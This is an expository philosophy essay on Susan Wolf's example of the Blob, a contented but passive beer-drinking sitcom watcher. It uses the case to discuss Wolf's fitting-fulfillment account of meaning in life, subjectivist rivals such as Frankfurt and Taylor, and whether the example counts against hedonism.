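# Susan Wolf's Blob: a contented but meaningless life

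## What is the Blob, and what was the example for?

The Blob is an imaginary person described by the American moral philosopher Susan Wolf. The Blob spends evening after evening drinking beer and watching situation comedies on television, suffers nothing and harms nobody. Wolf offers this as about as clear an example of a meaningless life as anyone could give. The example is relevant to what gives a life meaning and to well-being, which is how good a life is for the person living it.

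Wolf describes the Blob in only a few sentences. She speaks of "hazy passivity" and "a not unpleasant level of consciousness", and adds that the Blob has no connection to any other person or thing, is heading nowhere and achieves nothing. The Blob is mildly comfortable and a little foggy rather than blissful. Wolf says she has nothing against television or beer, and in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) she counts watching *Friday Night Lights* among the things that are good for her, along with fine chocolates and walks in the woods. She is troubled by a whole life with nothing else in it. Wolf doesn't say whether the Blob loves the sitcoms or merely has them on, or whether choice, illness or bad luck led to the sofa.

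### Where the example comes from

Wolf set out the example in "The Meanings of Lives", an essay in the textbook *Introduction to Philosophy: Classical and Contemporary Readings* (2007), and later reprinted it in her collection *The Variety of Values*. Writers often credit the Blob to the 2010 book instead. The two sources are easy to confuse because the book deals with the same subject and grew out of the Tanner Lectures that Wolf gave at Princeton in November 2007, the year the textbook came out. But the Blob doesn't appear in the book's two lectures, the four commentaries, Wolf's response to them or the index.

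The wrong date matters because the 2010 examples serve a different purpose. They include a man who copies out *War and Peace* by hand, a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish, and a Sisyphus whom the gods have drugged into adoring his stone. These people love what they do, and Wolf uses them to ask whether love is enough when its object is worthless. This leads to her "fitting fulfillment" view, the view that meaning comes from loving things worthy of love and engaging with them in a positive way. She never describes the Blob as loving anything. The closest example in the 2010 book is somebody on drugs who watches reruns of *Father Knows Best* "with rapture", but the Blob's evenings lack that rapture. A reader who groups the Blob with the 2010 examples will probably mistake it for a case of misplaced passion.

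The example may be older than the textbook. When Wolf wrote in 2010 that meaning comes from "actively engaging in projects of worth", she cited the 2007 essay and "Meaningful Lives in a Meaningless World" in a footnote. The philosophy department at Utrecht published the latter in June 1997, and Wolf's *Curriculum Vitae* (2013) lists her as a visiting professor there that summer. So Wolf was developing the idea at least ten years before the textbook, and the Blob might be that old too. The 2007 essay is still the safe source to cite for the example.

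### Meaning in life and the meaning of life

"What is the meaning of life?" can be understood as at least three questions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolf on the Meaning of Life*, a handout from a 2019 introductory course, separates them in the same order as Wolf's essay. Someone might be asking what a life stands for, as one asks what a word stands for, but lives do not belong to a language and so have no meaning of this kind. Someone might instead be asking what purpose human beings exist for, hoping that the answer will settle how to live. The usual secular reply is that we have no such purpose, because if no designer had us in mind, we are the product of physical processes.

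The secular reply still leaves the more modest question of what makes a particular person's life meaningful, which philosophers call the question of meaning *in* life. In the encyclopedia article *Life, meaning of*, Wolf (1998) had already listed the responses open to people who think the universe is indifferent. Some recommend suicide, some defiance and some irony. One can also turn away from cosmic significance and look for meaning elsewhere. "The Meanings of Lives" takes this last approach, which explains the plurals in its title. It concludes that lives can be meaningful even if life as a whole has no meaning.

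Meaning in this sense is a way for a life to be good, and philosophers generally distinguish it from happiness and moral rightness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* treats this as uncontroversial. The entry adds that one can hold that some lives have less meaning than others, or none, and still hold that the people who live them have equal moral status. Calling the Blob's life meaningless therefore doesn't imply that the Blob has lower moral status than anyone else.

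### Working backwards from meaningless lives

Wolf rejects early on the idea that a particular life is meaningful if the person living it finds it rewarding, satisfying or important. This idea is a form of subjectivism about meaning, the view that a life is meaningful if the person loves or is fulfilled by what it contains, whatever that is. She thinks people judge one another's lives as more or less meaningful all the time, and do not do it by finding out how satisfied the other person was.

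If inner satisfaction is not the test of a meaningful life, something else must be. Wolf looks for it by collecting lives that strike most people as meaningless and asking what each one lacks. There is some sense in this, because the standard models of a meaningful life (in the 2010 book Wolf mentions Gandhi, Einstein and Cézanne) have so many good features that it is hard to tell which one makes them meaningful. A life that has gone wrong in one identifiable respect is more informative. But the method relies on shared reactions, and a reader who doesn't feel that the Blob's life lacks anything will get nothing out of the first step.

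The Blob is that first step. Its life lacks activity, or rather involvement, because things pass in front of the Blob and it does nothing about them. *Susan Wolf*, Oxford University Press's quiz for students of the essay, includes the statement that the Blob's life is meaningless because the Blob is completely passive. This is right about how Wolf uses the case but a little too simple as an account of the case itself. The Blob also has no ties, no aim and no accomplishments, so plenty would still be wrong with its life even if it were not passive.

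Wolf's next group, which she labels the Useless, shows this. These people are busy. The idle rich move from one amusement to the next. A corporate executive works long hours under great stress solely to accumulate wealth. A pig farmer buys more land to grow more corn to feed more pigs, then sells the pigs to buy more land, so the reason for each step is always the next one. Wolf took the farmer from the British philosopher David Wiggins, whose 1976 lecture "Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life" is, in Wolf's summary, an argument against a purely subjective account of meaning. The idle rich presumably enjoy themselves and the executive presumably doesn't, so the fault they share is the lack of any valuable purpose, not how their days feel.

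An obvious objection to the pig farmer example is that farming feeds people, which is worth doing whatever the farmer's motives. Wolf offers a reply in the 2010 book, while discussing other characters. She imagines that Sisyphus unknowingly scares off vultures that would otherwise spread disease in a nearby town. If he doesn't care about the town, she argues, it is hard to see why this accident should make his life more meaningful. By the same reasoning, if bacon matters to the farmer only as a means to more land, producing it adds no meaning to the farmer's life, though it may benefit others.

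The Bankrupt actively pursue worthwhile projects, but they don't succeed. One spends a career building a company to hand on to the children, and shortly before retirement a new technology makes its product obsolete. Another is a scientist, weeks away from a result, when somebody else announces a breakthrough that makes a life's work redundant. A third has devoted years to a relationship that turns out to be a fraud. This last case also challenges subjectivism, since the relationship may have felt just like a good one until the fraud was discovered.

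### The definition, and how firm its parts are

Wolf's 2007 definition of a meaningful life combines what the three examples lack. Such a life is "actively and at least somewhat successfully engaged" in one or more projects "of positive value". The requirement of active engagement comes from the Blob, positive value from the Useless, and some success from the Bankrupt.

The MIT handout explains each of the terms. "Project" is broad and covers friendships and other continuing involvements as well as tasks with a goal. Being busy is not enough to count as "active". Wolf's example is the alienated housewife, whose days are full but whose heart is not in what she does. The Blob lacks engagement, value and success all at once, so that example alone can't show that engagement is needed *in addition to* the other two. The housewife does valuable work, and may do it well, but something still seems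 to be missing. Wolf uses "active engagement" to mean involvement in something a person cares about and identifies with, which both the housewife and the Blob lack.

Wolf leaves "positive value" vague on purpose, so that people with different ideas of what is valuable can accept the definition. It need not be moral value, since that would exclude most athletes and artists. But she does not let a project qualify simply because it seems valuable to the person pursuing it, since that would erase the difference between a life that is meaningful and one that only seems so. Her evidence for the difference is an experience people report, in which someone suddenly sees that their life so far has been empty. Such a person does not want the old illusion back, even though it would restore the feeling of meaning, which suggests that they wanted more than the feeling. The value Wolf has in mind is therefore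 nonsubjective, in the minimal sense that the person concerned can be wrong about it.

The demand for success has proved the weakest of the three, in large part because Wolf herself weakened it. Her 2010 book returns to the Bankrupt without using the name. Its examples are a scientist whom a colleague has overtaken, a farmer who loses to foreclosure the farm meant for the children, and a woman who learns that the man she built her life around has been lying to her. Wolf says these people would naturally call their lives wasted, and that anyone who held that success makes no difference would have to ignore this reaction. She then argues that the verdict is too harsh. The scientist failed to get the result but took part in the larger work of science, probably helped some graduate students, and exercised patience and integrity, which arguably have value in themselves.

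Robert Adams, one of the book's commentators, goes further with the example of Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944. The plot failed and led to hundreds of deaths, including Stauffenberg's, yet Adams finds his life extremely meaningful. Wolf agrees. She points out that the attempt did achieve one of its aims, which was to show the world that not all Germans were Nazis or cowards. Even if the world had never heard of it, she adds, Stauffenberg could still have looked back with pride on his courage. If courage in a good cause is success enough, hardly anyone who throws themselves into something worthwhile can fail completely, and the Bankrupt seem to have less meaning in their lives than they hoped for, rather than none. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Blob, who has not tried anything, and that is a good reason to treat the Blob as the central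 case.

### What the Blob does in the rest of the essay

After defining a meaningful life, Wolf asks whether people should care about having one. Many people want meaning in their lives, just as many people like country music. Nobody thinks that everyone ought to like country music, but we do tend to think that people ought to want meaning. Wolf finds this puzzling, because a meaningful life need not be morally better or happier than a meaningless one. The Blob's evening of beer and television, for example, may well feel better than an evening in the life of a tortured artist.

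That comparison connects the example to hedonism, the view that well-being consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Wolf holds that a lack of meaning is bad for the person whose life it is, even for someone who has no wish for meaning and would be no happier with it. She reasons that each of us is a very small part of the universe, and that a life devoted wholly to one's own satisfaction does not fit that fact. Joshua Lewis Thomas, in *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, accepts Wolf's definition of meaning but rejects her account of why people want it. He argues that awareness of our own smallness may explain why somebody takes up projects that happen to be meaningful, but not why anyone would want meaning itself.

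## Does the Blob support Wolf's fitting fulfillment view?

The Blob's life counts as meaningless on Wolf's fitting fulfillment view, but also on most competing views, so the example supports her theory less than one might expect.

### The 2010 view

In the 2007 essay Wolf worked backwards from lives that had gone wrong, but in the 2010 book she starts from two pieces of popular advice, to find your passion and to get involved in something larger than yourself. She takes this method from Aristotle, who began with the opinions of most people, or of the wise, and counted it in a theory's favor if it could explain and harmonize those opinions. Her own theory combines the two pieces of advice.

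Wolf takes involvement with something "larger than yourself" to mean involvement with something whose value has its source outside oneself. She doesn't take "larger" literally, since the stone that Sisyphus pushes up his hill might be very large. Nor does she take it to mean "more valuable", because someone who devotes their life to a disabled partner or a frail parent is caring for a person of equal value, and she wants to allow that such a life can be meaningful.

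Wolf's slogan is that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", provided that the person can do something about it. The view therefore has three parts. Subjective attraction means that the person cares fairly deeply about something and is gripped or excited by it. In the lectures Wolf mostly calls this fulfillment. Robert Adams objected that Stauffenberg, whom a witness described as "indescribably sad" on the night his plot failed, could have seen his life as meaningful without feeling good at all. Wolf then accepted that a range of positive attachments, including love, would be enough. The feeling also needn't be constant, so writing a book can be meaningful even if proofreading it bores the author.

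Objective worth is value that doesn't depend only on the person's own liking for the thing. Wolf requires active engagement because she thinks it isn't enough to recognize that something is valuable and approve of it. The person has to create, protect, promote, honor or otherwise actively affirm it.

### Why Wolf links the parts

A simpler theory would treat finding life fulfilling and contributing to something of outside value as separate conditions. Wolf calls this the Bipartite View and rejects it. She imagines someone who loves smoking pot all day and whose smoke happens to relieve the pain of a neighbor with AIDS. Both conditions hold, but the smoker doesn't care about the neighbor, and Wolf doubts that the accident adds any meaning, just as she does when Sisyphus scares off the vultures. We could add a similar accident to the Blob's life by imagining a lonely neighbor who takes comfort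 in the sitcom laughter coming through the wall. This would make the Blob's evenings slightly more useful, but it wouldn't make them any less empty.

The smoker lacks a connection between the fulfillment and the good. Wolf thinks that finding something fulfilling involves seeing it as good in some independent way. Eating a perfectly ripe peach can be an intense pleasure, but we wouldn't normally call it fulfilling. In a meaningful life, then, people are attracted to something partly because they believe it is worthwhile, and they are right.

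The table compares five cases on the three parts. "Active engagement" means the same as in the 2007 essay, so being busy is not enough.

| Case | Subjective attraction | Objective worth | Active engagement | Wolf's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Blob | None that she describes | No | No | Meaningless |
| Sisyphus Fulfilled, drugged to love rolling his stone | Yes | No | Yes, but in a futile task | Not meaningful |
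| The all-day pot smoker | Yes | No | Doubtful | Not meaningful |
| The alienated housewife | Perhaps love for her family, but no fulfillment in her work | Yes | No, she goes through the motions | Lacking in meaning, though not utterly meaningless |
| The carer for one needy person | Yes, if the caring is fulfilling | Yes | Yes | Can be meaningful |

To show that a theory needs a particular part, we want a life that lacks only that part. The Blob is no use for this because it seems to lack all three parts of Wolf's view. If someone says that the Blob's life is meaningless because sitcoms are worthless, someone else can say that the trouble is the Blob's indifference to them, and nothing in Wolf's description settles the matter. But Wolf never used the Blob to settle it. In 2007 she used the Blob to argue for engagement and the Useless to argue for worth. In 2010 her main argument for worth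 rests on Sisyphus Fulfilled.

### Sisyphus Fulfilled

In the myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. In *Good and Evil* (1970), the American philosopher Richard Taylor imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. The stone still rolls back, and nothing comes of the work. Taylor thought Sisyphus's life would now have a meaning for him, and Kauppinen (2014), in *Meaning and Happiness*, takes Taylor to hold that this is the only sense in which any life could be meaningful.

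Wolf disagrees. She suggests that the drug may have made Sisyphus feel this way by giving him delusions, so that he sees something in stone-rolling that isn't there. Or it may have dulled his mind, so that he no longer notices how futile the work is and can't imagine anything better. Either way, he is worse off than before in at least one respect. Wolf doesn't insist that he is worse off overall. She says that people who would rather be the happy Sisyphus than the miserable one may still agree that it is better not to be Sisyphus at all.

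But this doesn't show that love needs a worthy object. Taylor thinks there is no fact about the value of stone-rolling that Sisyphus could get wrong, so he wouldn't accept that Sisyphus is deluded. He could accept that the drug has dulled Sisyphus's mind, and that this is bad for Sisyphus, and still say that rolling the stone means something to him.

The drug is also a distraction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one argument for subjectivism is that a meaningful life is an authentic one, meaning one that is true to oneself. Someone who believes this can object to the injection, because the love isn't really Sisyphus's own, without objecting to rolling the stone. People who haven't been drugged are a better test of whether meaning requires worth. The encyclopedia mentions a person who makes a point of keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on their head, and Wolf's own examples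 of long-distance spitting and collecting a big ball of string. Some subjectivists accept that such a life could be meaningful. Readers who can't accept this have a reason to believe in objective worth that the Blob example doesn't provide.

### What subjectivists can say about the Blob

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a subjectivism that is more demanding than it sounds. Partridge (2020), in *Affinity, Worth, and Fecundity*, quotes his claim that "devoting oneself to what one loves suffices to make one's life meaningful". On his view, the things a person loves needn't have objective value, and the person needn't even think they are good. This differs from Wolf's view, on which fulfillment itself includes a judgment of worth.

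But Frankfurt does require love. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of his view, the amount of meaning in a life depends entirely on the person's loving or caring, so a life without either has none. The Blob, as Wolf describes it, is devoted to nothing, not even to the sitcoms. Frankfurt can therefore call its life meaningless without judging the worth of what it watches. Taylor can probably say the same, since the Blob, unlike the drugged Sisyphus, doesn't have its heart in what it does. Other subjectivists tie meaning to achieving one's most important goals, or to having a reason to get out of bed in the morning, and the Blob does badly by these standards too.

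Nomy Arpaly, a commentator in Wolf's 2010 book, sketches a version on which a life is meaningful if the ten things a person cares about most are related in a good way to the things the person does all the time. She imagines a child with an intellectual disability, living in an institution, who works hard to learn how to keep a goldfish while the other children doze in front of the television. She thinks the fish gives his life meaning through the challenge, pride and company it brings him, and she does not appeal to the objective value of goldfish. The same explanation would account for the lack of meaning in the dozing children's lives and in the Blob's.

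The Blob is a problem only for a subjectivist who thinks that mild contentment is enough. Frankfurt and Taylor ask for more than that.

### A Blob who loves sitcoms

Suppose the Blob had what Frankfurt says it lacks, so that it adored sitcoms and looked forward to them all day. Frankfurt should then say that its life has meaning, at least if adoring sitcoms amounts to devotion, but Wolf would disagree. She lists someone on drugs who watches *Father Knows Best* "with rapture" among people who feel fulfilled but are mistaken about the value of what fulfills them. This viewer isn't bored or half asleep, so Wolf must be objecting to the object of the rapture. The altered Blob resembles Sisyphus Fulfilled, and the two theories now disagree about it.

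Suppose the Blob also studies the sitcoms closely. It works out how a joke in the first scene prepares one in the last, compares the writers, and notices when a series starts to repeat itself. Wolf's verdict is harder to predict here, because her remarks on crosswords point in different directions. In her lectures, she lists doing endless crossword puzzles alongside smoking pot as a worthless way to fill a life. She is more generous in her response to the commentators, where she mentions *Wordplay*, a documentary whose subjects range from people who do a puzzle each day as a harmless pleasure to Will Shortz, the crossword editor of the *New York Times*, who designed his own college degree in "enigmatology". She concludes that value can grow out of an interest that began as mere liking, as people develop skills around it and share it with others. Even being a fan can connect a person to neighbors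 and give them something to talk about.

Wolf had already suggested, in a 2002 essay that Partridge discusses, that people deciding what to care about should consider what further value their caring might produce. Her examples were the pianist Glenn Gould's relation to Bach and the filmmakers Merchant and Ivory's relation to post-Victorian fiction. Partridge calls this potential to produce further value fecundity, and argues that it matters to people who want to live meaningfully, though a life can be meaningful without it. A Blob whose studies led to good criticism or better sitcoms would have it. A Blob who only accumulated observations might have a little of what Wolf values, since it would be exercising a skill, but it would still lack the company of others.

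This makes the Blob hard to repair as a test case. If we add enough love and attention to satisfy Frankfurt, we may also add some of the worth that Wolf requires. The hair-counter and the stone-roller are better tests because it is hard to see what their devotion could lead to.

### The monk and the problem of passive appreciation

A contemplative monk might live alone, spend his days in silent prayer and benefit nobody. Outwardly, he would be much like the Blob, sitting still, making nothing and changing nothing. Yet many people who think the Blob's life is meaningless would hesitate to say the same of the monk's. Anyone who explains the Blob's failure by its passivity therefore has to explain why the monk's life seems different.

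Wolf's wording leaves room for appreciation to count as activity. She says that "mere passive recognition", even with a positive attitude, isn't sufficient, but she lists honoring a valuable thing among the ways to engage with it. In the 2002 essay, as Partridge quotes it, the list includes giving "honor and appreciation to what one loves". The monk's prayer takes discipline, he can do it well or badly, and he has organized his life around it. Watching television requires nothing of the Blob. On this account, activity is a matter of attention and commitment rather than bodily movement.

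But the devoted student of sitcoms also pays close attention, so if attention is all that separates the monk from the Blob, it separates the student from the Blob too. Wolf could reply that God, or whatever the monk contemplates, is worthier of attention than a sitcom. The object's worth would then play the role she gave to activity, and whether the monk's life is meaningful would depend on whether he is right about the object. Wolf accepts a risk of this kind when she says that people who stake their lives on something they think valuable may turn out to be "worshipping a false god". An atheist who still finds the monk's life meaningful would have to locate the value somewhere else, perhaps in his patience and self-discipline.

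Wolf is probably best read as holding that the monk differs from the original Blob in both respects, and from the student of sitcoms mainly in the worth of what he attends to. This reading preserves the activity requirement but makes it much less distinct from caring, because a person who attends lovingly to something for years is already engaged with it in most of the ways that matter.

Other philosophers doubt that meaning requires activity. The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia notes recent arguments that being loved, or mere rest, can give a life some meaning. If being loved is enough, a devoted sister would add some meaning to the Blob's life, even if the Blob ignored her. Rest is less help to the Blob, because we usually rest from something and the Blob has nothing to rest from.

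### Must a meaningful life feel meaningful?

Subjectivists reject Wolf's requirement of worth, and some objectivists reject her requirement of attraction. Kauppinen holds that a life is meaningful to the degree that certain feelings about it would be fitting, among them pride in what one has done, fulfillment in what one is doing and confidence about what comes next. The person doesn't have to have these feelings. In his view, the person makes them fitting by engaging in challenging projects that shape who they are, build on their past and succeed in pursuing something objectively valuable.

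Kauppinen's most forceful argument is that Wolf's view rules out a kind of mistake. Wolf insists that people can be wrong when they think their lives are meaningful. But if fulfillment is necessary for meaning, people who feel unfulfilled can't be wrong when they think their lives lack meaning. Kauppinen finds this implausible, since a person can surely fail to appreciate a good life as well as overrate a bad one. An example in Wolf's own book seems to support him. She says Tolstoy went through a period when he couldn't see the value of his novels, though they had made his life meaningful. Wolf can answer that Tolstoy was presumably gripped by the novels while he wrote them, and that his later gloom doesn't cancel this. That answer wouldn't work for a writer who produced equally good novels but was miserable throughout.

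Kauppinen also has a reply to the pot smoker example. He agrees that accidental benefits add no meaning, but thinks this shows only that the good must be connected to the person's goals. A doctor who sets out to cure patients and succeeds has that connection, whether or not the work feels fulfilling. This seems right, so the smoker gives Wolf less support than she supposes. The alienated housewife is a better case for Wolf, but Kauppinen could say that the housewife's chores don't shape who she is, which would explain what is missing without mentioning how she feels.

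Partridge takes a position between the two. He thinks Wolf is right to advise people to look for projects they have an affinity for, but that her requirement is too strong as it stands. His counterexample, the Exiled Daughter, is meant to show that someone can want and care about their main project, feel badly disaffected with it, and still have a meaningful life. He suspects that worth may be sufficient for meaning, and that Wolf's claims about affinity belong to a theory of happiness. Happiness would then help people create lasting value but would not be part of what makes their lives meaningful.

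None of these objectivists needs to revise the verdict on the Blob. The Blob has no challenging project and has achieved nothing, so it has nothing to be fittingly proud of, whatever it feels.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, subjectivism was dominant in the middle of the twentieth century but lost that position in the last quarter, as philosophers became more willing to defend objective value. Wolf's view, which combines attraction and worth, has been very influential since, and relatively few objectivists leave attitudes out. Some hold that attraction adds to meaning but isn't necessary for it. On that view, a Mother Teresa who was bored by her charity work would have a somewhat meaningful life, and a more meaningful one if she took pride in the work. Pride in its evenings would not add meaning to the Blob's life in this way, because those evenings contain no valuable work.

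## Does the Blob count against hedonism?

At first sight the Blob is a counterexample to hedonism, because its life feels all right and yet hardly anyone would choose it. The argument has four steps:

1. The Blob's experience is pleasant enough.
2. The Blob's life lacks meaning.
3. A lack of meaning is bad for the Blob.
4. So well-being is not only a matter of experience.

A hedonist can accept the first two steps, because hedonism is a theory of well-being and implies nothing about meaning. The objection therefore depends on the third step, which has to mean that a lack of meaning is bad in itself, not just because it makes the Blob feel empty, which hedonists already count as bad. Wolf concludes only that if meaning is an ingredient of a good life and isn't purely subjective, a hedonistic conception of self-interest "will not do". Wolf (1997), in *Happiness and Meaning*, had already defended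 the condition, arguing that meaningfulness is an important element of a good life and therefore part of enlightened self-interest.

Some philosophers would question the second step. Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The Meaning of Life, Equality and Eternity*, hold that people's lives have personal meaning if they spend them intentionally producing more good than bad, even if the good is only for themselves. A Blob that opened a beer to feel comfortable would intentionally produce a little good, so its life might have a little meaning. But they also say that someone who whiles away the time in a coffee shop, and feels that it is a waste, gets no meaning from sitting there. The Blob's "hazy passivity" sounds closer to this second case.

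### A worked example

Many people probably accept the third step because they compare the Blob with someone whose life is hard but meaningful, such as Wolf's tortured artist. They feel that the artist is better off and assume that hedonism implies the opposite, but it does so only if the Blob's life contains more pleasure. The figures below are invented, and we assume that each of 16 waking hours can be scored for how pleasant it is.

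| Life | Pleasant hours | Unpleasant hours | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Blob | 16 at +1 | None | 16 |
| A tortured artist | 8 at +4 | 8 at −3.5 | 4 |
| The same artist with better good hours | 8 at +6 | 8 at −3.5 | 20 |

Hedonism implies that the Blob's day is better than the artist's first day and worse than the artist's second. The ranking changes when the artist's good hours score above +5.5, and nobody can tell from Wolf's description whether they do. Someone who feels sure the artist is better off may just be imagining that the good hours are very good. The Blob's score is also uncertain, because "not unpleasant" might mean only +0.2 an hour, which would give the Blob 3.2 for the day and put the artist ahead even on the first day.

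The Blob therefore counts against hedonism only if it has more pleasure than Wolf describes. We could raise its score to +3 an hour (48 a day) or give it a longer life. If the Blob lives 80 years at 16 a day and the second artist lives 60 years at 20 a day, the Blob has the higher total, because 80 × 16 is 1,280 and 60 × 20 is 1,200.

Critics of hedonism usually choose examples with plenty of pleasure. Ben Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, discusses Porky, a character invented by Fred Feldman. Porky spends all his time in a pigsty, where he gets great pleasure from obscene sexual activities and is never bored, lonely or ill. He is a harder case for hedonists than the Blob because he enjoys himself so much more. But disgust may distort our judgment of Porky, and the Blob isn't disgusting. A Blob who enjoyed its evenings as much as Porky enjoys the pigsty would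 be a better test than either.

The Blob still wouldn't be a perfect counterexample. Hedonism, on Bramble's definition, implies that any two beings who feel the same pleasures and pains are well and badly off in the same respects. A perfect counterexample would need two lives that feel exactly alike, only one of which is meaningful, but the Blob's life and the artist's feel very different. Sisyphus Fulfilled comes closer, since we can compare him with someone who is just as fulfilled by worthwhile work.

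### Why would a lack of meaning be bad for the Blob?

In the 2007 essay, Wolf supports the third step by asking how we would feel about a friend who had wasted their life and never realized it. She thinks we would be sorry, and that our friend's failure to notice wouldn't make it all right. This suggests that we consider a lack of meaning a misfortune for the friend, whether or not the friend ever feels it.

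Her other argument is that each of us is only a speck in the universe. Solipsism is the view that nothing exists except oneself. She calls a life spent wholly on one's own gratification "practically solipsistic" because someone who lives this way acts as if nothing else in the universe had value.

Wolf models this on an argument by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel about other people's pain. I think my own pain gives me a reason to stop it, and the reason seems to come from what pain is like, not from the fact that it is mine. Other people's pain is just as real, so it gives me a reason to stop it too. If I ignored it, I would be acting as if other people weren't real. Wolf applies the same reasoning to value in general.

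The argument fits the idle rich better than it fits the Blob. The idle rich choose one amusement after another, which suggests that they put their own enjoyment first. The Blob hardly chooses anything. Staying on the sofa doesn't express the belief that one's own enjoyment comes first, just as staying at home on election day doesn't express the belief that elections are unimportant.

Wolf may not need the Blob to express a belief. In her lectures she says that connecting with outside value "harmonizes with" the fact that nobody has a privileged place in the universe, and a life can fail to harmonize with a fact without denying it. But a cat that sleeps all day also fails to harmonize with this fact, and we don't think this is bad for the cat. Wolf could answer that the Blob, unlike the cat, is able to recognize and respond to other values. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that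 the Blob is badly off because it doesn't use its abilities. Someone who has never thought about the size of the universe could also believe that it is bad for people to leave their abilities unused.

Another puzzle is why value has to lie outside oneself. If the Blob is no more important than anyone else, it is no less important either, and its comfort should count as much as a stranger's. If two Blobs in neighboring flats fetched each other's beer, it would be strange for this to make both lives more meaningful when fetching their own beer would not. Wolf recognizes the puzzle and replies that looking after oneself is perfectly worthwhile, but that meaning depends on whether a life would seem worthwhile from a point of view outside it. Persson and Savulescu find this unsatisfactory. Even if it is right about what meaning is, it doesn't explain why lacking meaning is bad for the Blob.

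The speck argument has the same gap. Wolf grants that a person who lives only for their own gratification isn't strictly irrational. Even if they were, that fault wouldn't necessarily harm them. Someone who ignores other people's pain does wrong, but most of the harm falls on those other people. Nagel's argument concerns reasons for acting, so Wolf's version could show at most that the Blob has a reason to get off the sofa, not that it is worse off if it stays there.

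Wolf's lectures contain a more promising explanation, based on human needs. People tend to look at themselves from the outside and want to think well of what they see. They also want not to be alone. Working on something of independent value helps with both, because other people can in principle appreciate it. Wolf adds that feeling these interests are satisfied isn't enough to satisfy them, just as feeling accompanied doesn't stop a lonely person from being alone. If the Blob has an unmet need of this kind, that is clearly relevant to its own good. But Wolf describes the interests as "pervasive, even if not universal", and nothing in her description shows that the Blob has them. She does say that a person can have such an interest without ever putting it into words, but this is harder to believe of the Blob than of a busy parent who never thinks about meaning.

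### Thomas's objection

To show that a sense of our own smallness doesn't explain the desire for meaning, Thomas imagines two scientists, Andy and Beth, competing for a single grant. Whoever gets it will cure cancer, and the other will achieve nothing significant. Beth only wants to relieve suffering, so she doesn't mind who wins. Andy wants a meaningful life, so he wants the grant himself. He would want it even if Beth were the better scientist and her cure would be cheaper and more effective.

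Beth has the attitude that the speck argument recommends, since she gives herself no special importance. Yet she doesn't care whether the meaningful life is hers or Andy's. Thomas concludes that the desire for meaning is self-interested. This makes the speck argument even less useful against hedonism. The Blob could agree that it is a speck, be pleased that Beth is curing cancer, and go on watching television. If somebody else would provide whatever the Blob could contribute, its inactivity wouldn't reduce the amount of value in the universe.

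Thomas's conclusion may still help Wolf in another way. If people want meaning for their own sake, they presumably think it would be good for them, and they might be right. Thomas considers the idea that meaningful lives give people something to be proud of, but he thinks the deeper explanation is that we know we will die and want to leave something of ourselves behind. This explains why a meaningless life would be bad for people who fear vanishing without a trace, but the contented Blob shows no sign of that fear. A lasting trace also doesn't have to be valuable. Persson and Savulescu mention Herostratus, who burned down the Temple of Artemis so that people would remember him forever.

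### Could the Blob lack meaning without lacking well-being?

A hedonist can agree that something is wrong with the Blob's life but deny that the problem is a lack of well-being. The philosopher Chris Heathwood points out that positive well-being is only one way a life can be good, and that moral goodness is another. Bramble reports that Heathwood defends hedonism against the Porky example by arguing that we notice Porky's life lacks "dignity, virtue, or achievement" and mistake this for a lack of well-being. The Blob's life also lacks achievement, so we could be making the same mistake about the Blob.

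Wolf's best answer is that we want meaning for the people we love, and want it for their sake. Parents who hope their child won't turn into the Blob aren't worried about the total amount of achievement in the world. This has some force, but parents also hope their children will be honest, even when they will lose something by it. We can want a good thing for a person without thinking it will make them better off.

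Bramble offers a positive argument that nothing can benefit or harm us unless it affects what our experiences are like. If something could benefit or harm us without doing so, he argues, it could also do this after we are dead. But Van Gogh's enormous fame after his death didn't make his life any less unfortunate, so Bramble concludes that posthumous benefits don't exist. He admits that this isn't decisive, because the benefits might exist but be small. Wolf also has a reply specific to meaning, which in her view requires active engagement. Dead people can't engage in anything, which would explain why meaning can benefit only the living, even if it can do so without changing how they feel.

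Wolf doesn't claim that a more meaningful life is always better for the person overall, which narrows her dispute with the hedonist. She asks whether someone who adopts a child with severe disabilities is better off than they would have been with an easier and more pleasant life, and says there may be no answer. So she can accept that the Blob is better off than the tortured artist in one respect and worse off in another. The hedonist accepts that the Blob is better off, but not that it is worse off in any respect.

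### Are we reacting to boredom or regret?

People who imagine the Blob's life usually imagine living it themselves, and most of them would be bored within a week. They may also expect the Blob to look back at seventy and be horrified. Boredom and horror are unpleasant, so a hedonist can agree that a life containing them is worse.

The Blob might even be having a worse time than it realizes. Bramble quotes an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which someone has lived with a whining refrigerator for so long that they no longer notice the noise. When it stops, they discover that they have a headache and that the noise had been spoiling their experience. A dull malaise could be spoiling the Blob's evenings in the same way.

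Wolf can remove these possibilities by stipulation, and the case of the friend who never wakes up already excludes regret. But readers don't always manage to ignore what an author has ruled out. A hedonist can also feel sorry for this friend, who missed many better pleasures.

To separate the two views, suppose that the Blob was never capable of enjoying anything more than beer and sitcoms. This is plausible enough, since Wolf mentions people whose temperament makes it difficult to love anything in the right way. The Blob has then missed no pleasure it could have had. A hedonist might still call its temperament unlucky but, unlike Wolf, can't say that it would have been better off doing something worthwhile that it enjoyed no more. Readers who agree with Wolf have about the best reason to reject hedonism that the example can provide, but I doubt that everyone will agree.

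### Are the Blob's pleasures poor ones?

Hedonists can also say that the Blob is badly off because its pleasures aren't worth much. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that people who have experienced two pleasures are the right judges of which is better. On this view, an hour with a great novel could be worth more than many hours of mild drowsiness.

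The usual objection is that Mill has to explain what makes a pleasure higher. If a higher pleasure is one that is more pleasant, the difference in quality is only a difference in quantity. If two pleasures are equally pleasant and one still counts for more, something besides pleasantness seems to contribute to well-being. Bramble, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, notes that many philosophers think the pleasures of friendship and learning add more to a life than equally pleasurable ones from sex, drugs or "lazing around".

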